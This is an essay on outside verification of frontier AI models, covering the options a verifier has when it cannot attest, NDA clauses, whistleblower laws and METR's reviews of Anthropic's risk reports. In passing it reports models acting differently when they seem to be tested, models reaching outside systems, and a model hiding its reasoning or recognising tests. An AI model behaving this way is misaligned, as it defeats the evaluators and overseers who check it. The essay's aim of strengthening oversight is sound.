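# What a verifier can do when it cannot sign: resignation, noisy withdrawal and dissent in AI evaluation

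## When an AI evaluation cannot be attested, and what the verifier can then signal

An attestation is a signed public statement by an outside party that the evidence supports a company's claim. Financial auditors have attested to company accounts for well over a century. In the last few years, the companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, have begun to ask outside bodies to check claims about those models, above all the claim that a model lacks some dangerous capability. The developer is the company that builds the model and makes the claim, and the verifier is the outside person or body asked to attest to it.

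Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and its safety report states that the model gives no real help to an untrained person who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer hires a verifier to confirm this, gives it three weeks, and has it sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the verifier to reveal what it learns and sometimes even that it was hired. After three weeks, the verifier will not sign the attestation. The developer can publish the report anyway, and readers who never knew about the verifier will not notice that a signature is missing.

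The claim in dispute is roughly that a particular version of the model, with particular safeguards, stayed below a stated threshold on a set of tests, and that the tests were good enough for the result to mean something. This is narrower than "the model is safe". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes a wider activity, of which attestation is one half. In its definition, outside auditors rigorously check what developers claim about safety and security, and also measure the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep and secure access to non-public information.

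That last condition explains why the developer does not publish everything and let readers judge. Many of the details are legitimately confidential, as Brundage and colleagues put it, and take expertise to interpret. In the biological case, the test questions and the model's best answers might amount to instructions. A cybersecurity test may contain working attacks. Any test that becomes public can also end up in the next model's training data, which spoils it as a test. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. So users, insurers, investors and policymakers get a conclusion they cannot check from someone who has seen the evidence. A refusal to sign puts them in a worse position, because a full explanation of it would often consist of material the NDA covers.

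### Four reasons for not signing

The simplest reason a verifier cannot sign is that it has the evidence it needs and thinks the claim is false or overstated. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) gives the example of an evaluator that finds a serious cybersecurity vulnerability in a frontier model, whose developer disputes the finding or pushes to narrow its scope. (Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in how the rules turn out.) Such disagreements can be honest on both sides. Two competent teams may judge differently how much help to an untrained person counts as "real help".

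A verifier may also lack the evidence to form any opinion, for example because the developer restricted its access or time. Auditors call this a scope limitation. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents can leave an auditor as helpless as none. In his view, auditors mainly need access to people. A developer could therefore make an audit impossible by keeping its engineers out of reach, even if it handed over every file it has.

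Evidence can also be missing when the verifier has ample access, because nobody knows how to run the test properly. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the lab, told Krywko that newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows them recognizing whom they are talking to, and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem. A verifier that declines to sign for this reason, like one that was short of time, does so because it cannot form an opinion. But here the developer has done nothing wrong, and in fairness the verifier should say so if it can.

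Loss of trust in the developer is a deeper problem. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it, and only at the highest can it rule out materially significant deception. In January 2026 they put the best existing practice at the first level and judged the top two not yet feasible, so every attestation then available rested in part on the developer's word. If the verifier catches the developer in a false statement, or learns from a newspaper what the developer should have disclosed, it has reason to doubt every other statement it accepted. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord described below that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's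 models began hacking outside systems. A verifier that had relied on management's assurances and heard nothing of such warnings would have to ask what else it had missed.

The verifier may also be unable to sign because it has lost its own independence. It may have helped to design the safeguards it is now supposed to judge, a conflict that Desai singles out. It may have sold the developer other services, or its lead tester may have taken a job there. A verifier can also lose its independence slowly. When Dario Amodei, the head of the developer Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies alongside the staff, the law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo, also in Krywko's article, described auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks, and find it hard to criticise people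 who have become almost friends.

Outsiders need to know which of these has happened because each calls for a different response. A disagreement concerns the model itself, so a regulator who hears of one has reason to examine the model before release. Missing evidence leaves the claim unchecked, though it may well be true. If the developer denied access, that reflects on its conduct, and the remedy is to give a verifier proper access. If the tests were too weak, they need to be improved. If the verifier no longer trusts the developer, earlier attestations that relied on the same people and records need to be reviewed. A verifier that has lost its independence should be replaced, but its departure is not evidence about the model, and a successor might sign the same claim in good conscience.

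If outsiders cannot tell why a verifier did not sign, the developer can offer the most harmless explanation, such as a scheduling conflict, and a verifier bound by an NDA cannot contradict it. If the public instead mistakes a routine conflict of interest for a warning about a dangerous model, the developer is harmed unfairly and will be more reluctant to hire another verifier. The reasons can also overlap. A developer that expects an unfavourable finding has a motive to cut the access needed to reach it, so the verifier may record a scope limitation when the developer was in fact preventing a disagreement.

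### The signals, from quiet to loud

A verifier with a concern will normally begin inside the company, taking it to successively higher levels and in the end to the board. Lawyers and auditors call this up-the-ladder reporting. Nobody outside hears of it, so it is a step that comes before any signal. After that the verifier has roughly six courses:

- Silent exit. The verifier or the developer ends the engagement, and neither gives public notice that it ended or, often, that it existed.
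- Modified opinion. The verifier signs an opinion that is not clean: a qualified opinion finds the claim sound except for a stated matter, an adverse opinion finds it unsound, and a disclaimer states that the verifier could form no opinion.
- Published dissent. The verifier stays in the engagement, or completes it, and publishes a statement of where it disagrees with the developer.
- Resignation with a filed reason. The verifier leaves, and a rule requires someone to put the departure and the dispute behind it on record, much as American listed companies must file a notice when their financial auditor resigns.
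- Noisy withdrawal. The verifier leaves and tells a regulator or the public that it has left and no longer stands behind certain documents, which lawyers call disaffirming them. It keeps the confidential reason to itself.
- Report to an authority. The verifier takes the substance of its concern to a body with the power to act on it, whether or not it also leaves.

These signals are ordered by how alarming they are, but a more alarming signal is not necessarily more informative. For example, a noisy withdrawal is harder to ignore than an adverse opinion but gives the reader much less information about what is wrong.

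The right signal also depends on why the verifier cannot attest. A modified opinion works well for disagreement, where it can be qualified or adverse, and for missing evidence, where it can be a disclaimer. It works badly when the verifier no longer believes the developer, because a finding that the claim is sound "except for" one matter assumes that the rest of the evidence is honest. A verifier that has lost its independence has no standing to give any opinion. In these last two cases the verifier will probably have to leave, and what outsiders learn depends on how publicly it can do so.

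### Outside checking in December 2026

Until recently, people who tested frontier models could do little on that list. METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, worked on early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. Its 2024 note, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, describes this work as informal pilots or research collaborations, not the audits some readers had taken it for. All of the work was under NDA, and METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that the findings would inform release decisions, and METR lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. If it had concluded that one of the developers was wrong, it could only have withdrawn silently unless that developer consented to something more.

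Since then METR has published disagreements with developers under its own name, and evaluators now negotiate over the right to publish, one agreement at a time. Amodei's September proposal would give evaluators embedded at Anthropic access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and let them publish their findings, subject to redaction of security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that developers typically grant non-public access through bespoke contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. In September Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit.

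The US government also tests models itself. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). An executive order of 2 June added a voluntary pre-release review for "covered frontier models", according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. An authority knows from the start when a government tester cannot confirm a claim, but not necessarily when a private verifier under contract to the developer cannot.

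The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers private verifiers. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026, after a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. First, the company runs internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks among others. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems the team finds. Third, an independent external auditor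 or evaluator also assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted the next day, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. Its text, quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reads: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was only "a start".

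The accord gave no dates. They came from a meeting on 3 December between the six companies and the administration's AI task force. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and earlier headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, which receives the filings when a listed company's auditor resigns. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the board is weaker. Each company "will aim" to have the independent committee meet by that same January date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor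 model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

A company may hire an auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would test its controls against, which is awkward for the auditor. The job also changed between the two documents, from assessing whether controls work in September's to helping "monitor model safety" in December's. Neither is quite the same as attesting that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because an auditor could find that every control works and still think the developer's claim about biological weapons is wrong.

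Desai complains that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. The gap is wider where an auditor declines to give a clean opinion. In the four layers as Mascellino reports them, the auditor's findings go up the ladder to a committee of the developer's own board and no further. No layer provides for a published opinion, specifies what form an unfavourable one should take, or requires the company to announce that an auditor has resigned or been dismissed. Under the wording of the December statement, a company that hires an auditor on 30 December and parts with it in mid-January has kept its promise. It could then look for a more agreeable successor, and outsiders might see only the successor's signature. Brundage and colleagues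 propose standardised terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for auditors in this way, but the accord contains none.

Reports to an authority are in a similar state. When the task force began work in October, it told AI labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That call went to the developers, so a verifier that learns of an incident its client has not reported would still have to find out whether its NDA lets it report the incident itself.

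## What a nondisclosure agreement lets an AI evaluator say

A nondisclosure agreement is an ordinary contract, and the two sides can put almost anything in it. They sign it before testing starts, when neither knows what the tests will find. If the verifier later discovers that it cannot attest, the contract already determines most of what the verifier may tell anyone. Many of these contracts are still private as of December 2026, but developers and evaluators have publicly described enough of them to show how the important clauses work.

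### Six clauses and the signals they block

An agreement may require the evaluator to keep the engagement itself secret. Under METR's confidentiality policy as of February 2026, for example, only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer supplied it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". The policy also warns staff against confirming that METR does not have access to something, because outsiders could then work out by elimination what it does have access to.

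Under secrecy like this, a verifier cannot use its departure as a signal, because a noisy withdrawal or a filed resignation would reveal that the engagement existed. A published dissent would reveal it too. METR gives up the secrecy when it publishes a report, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, twelve of them on work in partnership with the developer. But an engagement that broke down before publication would not appear on such a list.

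Every NDA also has to define what counts as confidential. A narrow definition covers what the developer hands over, such as documents and access to a model. A broad one also covers whatever the verifier derives from that material, including its own test results. Under the broad definition, a verifier allowed to publish a modified opinion could perhaps print the word "adverse" but not the reason for it, and a verifier that dissented would have to do so without giving its evidence.

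Some of this secrecy is legitimate. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information, but an outsider may need those details to judge a model's risk. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), one person who knew of the labs' past dealings with evaluators said that what the labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what bears on risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

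Most developers will want to see a report before it is published. The agreement may let a developer only point out errors, or it may let the developer refuse approval of the whole report. A developer with a right of approval can block both the modified opinion and the published dissent, which leaves the verifier with a silent exit or, if the law allows it, a report to an authority. A review period without a deadline can have much the same effect, because a dissent published months after a model's release is too late to influence the release.

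A right of redaction is milder, because the developer can remove passages but cannot stop publication. Readers still get the verdict, but may not get the reasons for it. How much they lose depends a good deal on whether the verifier may comment on the gaps. METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 had redactions, and Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed them in an online discussion. They were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. Readers still have to take Sato's word for that, but they know roughly what is missing and who vouches for the rest.

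In November 2026 a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was highly sensitive commercially and could accelerate other developers. The company would not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but if it had disputed them, the committee could not have judged from the published text who was right.

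The termination clause settles who may end the engagement and whether anyone has to announce it, and it should also settle whether the verifier may still publish afterwards. If the right to publish lapses with the engagement, a developer that expects a dissent can block it by ending the engagement first. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke at its discretion. This is probably true of any voluntary arrangement, but it is a stronger objection to relying on METR to supervise Anthropic than to relying on it to report what it finds. A contract could let Anthropic end METR's access at any time and still let METR publish what it had found by then and disclose that its access had ended.

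A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the other party, whether or not the criticism reveals anything confidential. It would block a dissent based entirely on public information. It could also block a noisy withdrawal, because disaffirming a developer's safety report disparages it. The best-known example in AI comes from employment. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after press reports. An evaluator can impose something similar on itself. METR's policy is that staff should not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information and, outside official communications, should avoid sweeping statements about them.

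### The silent exit in METR's Frontier Risk Report

The evaluator METR has given the fullest public account of how such terms work in practice, describing its own compromises. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. It published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with notes on the process.

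Each company gave METR a wide range of non-public information and access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

The agreements gave the companies no right to approve that public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. A week before the planned publication date, it sent the companies a draft, explicitly as a courtesy notice, and then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information they supplied. Each company therefore controlled facts about itself but not METR's conclusions.

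METR also let any participating company leave for any reason before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the departure. A company could apparently have read its private report, disliked it, and left, judging by the order of the steps. It would not have needed a veto over the public report because it could leave before that report existed. The four named companies evidently stayed to the end, but readers can't tell from the public report whether a fifth started and left.

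Under this arrangement, METR agreed to keep quiet about its own reasons for leaving an engagement. It also agreed in advance that a developer's departure would not become a signal. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

The report opens with a redaction statement, a public note from the verifier on whether material removed at the developer's request mattered to its conclusions. METR's states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no company had redacted anything further that was important to METR's conclusions. The statement resembles an auditor's opinion, and METR uses the term "qualified" for the version it would have issued if it could not give this assurance. Such a statement takes little effort, and almost any NDA would allow it because it doesn't reveal what the missing passages say.

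The statement also has limits, which METR sets out. METR calls the decision about whether a redaction was important enough to mention "a subjective judgment call". The companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's key claims, and METR neither qualified the statement nor marked those places in the text. This is consistent with the statement's wording, because METR had seen the details and removing them did not change its own confidence. But readers had not seen them, so they were left with less support for the claims. In its reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports, METR (2026) applies a wider test, which includes whether it agrees with the company's stated reasons for each kind of redaction.

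METR admits that it depends on good working relations with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions, such as setting a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

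It is good editing for an evaluator to drop a claim it cannot defend, but relevance is a less strict standard, and the people applying it had reason to want the companies to work with them again. METR uses free access to the companies' models, which a company can withdraw and METR cannot buy elsewhere. It does not depend on AI companies for funding, which comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office.

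Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that METR avoided comparisons because it needed developers to share private evidence. Developers have more to lose by sharing such evidence if the assessor uses it to publish a ranking. On this view, METR gave up some pressure on the companies to get a better picture of the overall risk. Shlegeris adds that Redwood mostly does not face this trade-off, because it does not depend much on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them. That makes an organisation like Redwood freer to dissent, although it will often have seen less evidence.

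The process notes call for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public, but they do not promise to drop the silent exit. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It now keeps a separate statement of its approach to working with AI companies on projects that the public might rely on, and the exit terms in that statement, rather than the pilot's, are the relevant ones for judging its later work.

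### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 13 October Reuters reported that both companies had meanwhile been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

Reuters's account of the talks rests mainly on two people who declined to be named. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, these people said that until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control. One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October, five days before the Reuters story and a week before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR.

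The companies' replies are better evidence than the leaks, because they are on the record and concede part of the point. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and findings and decided what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports before publication until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

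Of the clauses described above, Anthropic confirmed a right to approve what new evaluators publish, and OpenAI confirmed a right to redact, along with the evaluator's right to complain about redactions. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a firm new to frontier models may misread what it finds, but it would justify only a right to correct errors, which is narrower than a right to approve publication. Under these terms, a new evaluator could reach an adverse conclusion and be unable to publish it.

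Reuters also saw a contract. According to Stan's summary, the labs already using it allow review firms to publish confidential details without the company's consent. Taken literally, this would be a remarkable concession, and it is hard to reconcile with what both companies said about redaction and review. The actual permission may be narrower, such as permission to publish conclusions that draw on confidential details. The summary is not enough evidence to conclude that any developer has given up control of its secrets.

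Behind the dispute is the companies' fear that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to a rival. The fear is reasonable, since the same few organisations evaluate several labs. Reuters reports discussions about having lab employees watch the embedded teams as they work, and about barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

Both would make the evaluator's work harder. An engineer who doubts a safety test will probably say so less freely in front of a colleague. A rule against working at two labs would keep an evaluator from comparing them. If the rule covered whole organisations as well as individuals, a small evaluator would depend on a single developer and could hardly afford to resign.

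### What the embedded evaluators agreed to

In September Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for this, and that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has since written that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. One contract need not make a firm as large as Accenture dependent on Anthropic, but Accenture would still lose income if the contract ended.

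If Anthropic treats Faculty as one of the new firms it mentioned to Reuters, it can also review and sign off Faculty's reports. Readers would then learn less from a favourable Faculty report than the word "independent" suggests, because they might never see an unfavourable one.

METR's terms at Anthropic are better. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The six METR staff involved can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic can remove some of a report's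 supporting material without being able to stop the report, as it did with the one that the Commons committee asked for.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive the people who build them, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside neural networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to have embedded evaluators with employee-level access. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the agreements fell short of that pledge.

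The four have different jobs, not all of which could lead to an attestation. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. METR's job is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run yet, and it sets its own priorities within that run. It could therefore dissent about that run but would have no basis for an opinion on other runs.

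Apollo published the most detailed terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and produce two public reports, each of which will include the questions the team could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. METR's redaction statement of May left out the effect on readers and covered only how important the missing material was to METR itself.

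Apollo also cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If auditors mainly need access to people, as Chiodo maintains, this rule restricts their most valuable evidence. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

This right lets Apollo give something close to a noisy withdrawal's warning without withdrawing. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team skipped a planned safety test, OpenAI will not confirm it, and Apollo finds no record either way. Apollo cannot publish the engineer's remark, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm information relevant to a particular conclusion, and that the conclusion is weaker as a result. Readers then know which conclusion to question, but not what the engineer said.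 OpenAI might have an innocent reason for declining, such as doubt about whether the engineer was right, so the notice is a reason to ask questions but not proof of a fault. The right's value also depends on whether it survives if either side ends the pilot early.

### Laws that override a nondisclosure agreement

When the contract blocks every signal, the verifier has to look to the law. Several statutes let people disclose information despite an NDA, but they were mostly written for employees who report lawbreaking. A verifier is an outsider, and it may only think that a test result means less than the developer claims.

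| Law | Does it protect an outside evaluator? | Does it cover a safety disagreement with no breach of law? |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US) | Yes, as an individual | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (US) | Yes, as an individual | No |
| SB 53 (California) | No, only certain employees | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | No |
| Whistleblower directive with the AI Act (EU) | Yes, including contractors' staff | Not as such, but it defines a breach broadly |

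The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The disclosure must be solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and the Act does not permit disclosure to the public. The immunity covers any "individual", including an evaluator's staff, but it is less clear whether it covers the evaluating organisation itself. It also does not mention claims for breach of contract, so a developer could still sue over the NDA, although a court might well refuse to enforce a contract that stops someone from reporting a crime.

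Under Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), nobody may impede an individual from communicating with the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. The rule protects outsiders as well as employees and binds private companies as well as listed ones. In 2024 whistleblowers from OpenAI relied on it when they complained to the SEC about the company's employment agreements.

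The rule covers only securities violations, so it helps an evaluator only when the developer of an unsafe model has also misled investors. This is more plausible than it was, since Reuters describes Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major share offerings. If a developer told investors that outside testing had cleared a model, and the tester knew that it had not, the tester could report this to the SEC regardless of its NDA. The tester would have nothing to report to the SEC if the developer had described its disagreement with the tester honestly.

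California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering the concern a verifier is likely to have. It bars developers from using contracts to stop a covered employee from telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee does not need to allege that any law was broken. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, so a verifier's belief that a developer's tests were sloppy would not be enough by itself.

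A covered employee is an employee of the developer responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An outside evaluator who does this work has no protection. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a wider definition that would have counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they did this work.

Two other parts of SB 53 help an evaluator indirectly. Large developers releasing a new frontier model must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, which makes it harder to keep a completed engagement secret. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a verifier believes a developer is making such statements, its staff can report the suspected violation in confidence under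 the federal trade secret immunity. However, SB 53 makes an exception for statements that are reasonable and in good faith, so this route is largely closed to a verifier that thinks the developer is honestly mistaken.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, places similar safety duties on developers but has no whistleblower section. People in New York must rely on the state's general labour law, which protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law was broken. The labour law also covers individual independent contractors, so a lone consultant testing a model might qualify. An employee of an evaluating organisation probably would not, because the law restrains the employee's own employer, not the developer.

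The European Union protects outsiders the most. Its 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed and the staff of contractors. Someone who reports through the proper channels, with reasonable grounds to think the report necessary, is not liable for breaking a confidentiality restriction, and no contract can waive that protection. The directive also protects the organisation the person works for from retaliation. It permits public disclosure if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public interest is imminent or manifest.

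The directive still requires a breach, but its definition includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A serious disagreement about whether a developer has done this could therefore be a disagreement about a breach, which is seldom true in the United States. It is uncertain how far an American evaluator who tested an American model in San Francisco could rely on the directive. The directive works through member states' national laws, which a California court hearing a claim under a California NDA would not be bound to apply.

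## Staying in the engagement and dissenting in public

A verifier that cannot give a clean attestation can stay in the engagement, finish the work and publish an opinion that explains what is wrong, as financial auditors have long done. Auditing rules specify which opinion each kind of problem calls for and when the auditor should withdraw instead.

### How auditors modify an opinion

Two standards cover most audits. AS 3105, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), applies to companies listed in the United States. ISA 705, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, applies in much of the rest of the world. Under both, the auditor chooses an opinion based on whether they have found an error or lack evidence, and on how much of the accounts the problem affects.

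An auditor who has enough evidence may conclude that the accounts contain a material error, meaning one large enough to influence people who rely on them. If the error affects only one part, such as the value of inventory, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which says the accounts are fair "except for" that item. If the error is also pervasive, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. Under ISA 705, an error is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items, if the items it affects make up a substantial part of the accounts, or if it concerns a disclosure that readers need to understand the accounts at all.

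An auditor faces a parallel choice when evidence is missing. It qualifies the opinion if any undetected errors could be material but not pervasive, and disclaims an opinion if they could be both material and pervasive.

Auditing standards treat a scope limitation more strictly when the client imposes it. Under ISA 705, the auditor must first ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor takes the matter to the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is none and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor should withdraw where that is practicable and lawful, and disclaim an opinion only where it is not. An auditor who has almost finished may reasonably stay and disclaim. Under the PCAOB's AS 3105, the auditor ordinarily disclaims when the client imposes a significant restriction. Other PCAOB standards point to withdrawal, for example when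 a client refuses to accept a report that the auditor has modified because of an illegal act.

Both standards also prohibit an auditor from disclaiming an opinion to avoid saying that it found a material error. The auditor also may not follow an adverse opinion or a disclaimer with reassuring opinions on individual items, because those could overshadow the main conclusion. AS 3105 requires a qualified opinion to use "except for" or similar wording, since "subject to" is not forceful enough.

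These rules apply fairly well to the claim that a model gives an untrained person no real help with a biological weapon. If the safeguards hold in every language but one, the verifier could qualify its opinion. If a simple prompt defeats them in all languages, it should give an adverse opinion. If the developer won't supply a version of the model without safeguards, the verifier cannot tell whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or the safeguards block it. That doubt affects every test result, so the verifier should disclaim an opinion or leave the engagement.

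The pressure that an auditor's dissent puts on a client does not carry over to AI evaluation. A listed American company must file audited accounts, and the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission do not normally accept accounts with a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, so the company usually gives way before the auditor has to issue one. No comparable rule stops a developer from releasing a model after an adverse opinion, so a dissent in AI matters only as far as somebody reads and acts on it.

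### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The evaluator METR has produced the closest thing AI has to a series of published opinions. Anthropic writes risk reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR has published five reviews of these reports or of sections in them. The terms of the reviews changed considerably over the series.

| Review | Subject | Non-public evidence METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | Changes Anthropic required |
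|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, test samples, written answers, one staff interview on those answers | Review before publication, by informal understanding only to protect secrets | None |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | One minor issue reworded |
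| 8 May 2026 | Automated research, February 2026 report | Survey questions and follow-up details, internal review, some monitoring results | Redaction and veto | None |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August 2026 report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | None |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, August 2026 report | Private version of the report, internal benchmark scores and training data, staff interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Extensive redactions in a companion assessment |

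The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), describes itself as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. Anthropic released it together with METR's review. "Sabotage" here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, and contributes to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that this risk was very low. METR's main disagreement was with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might learn to pursue a bad goal, or to recognise a test, without writing the thought down.

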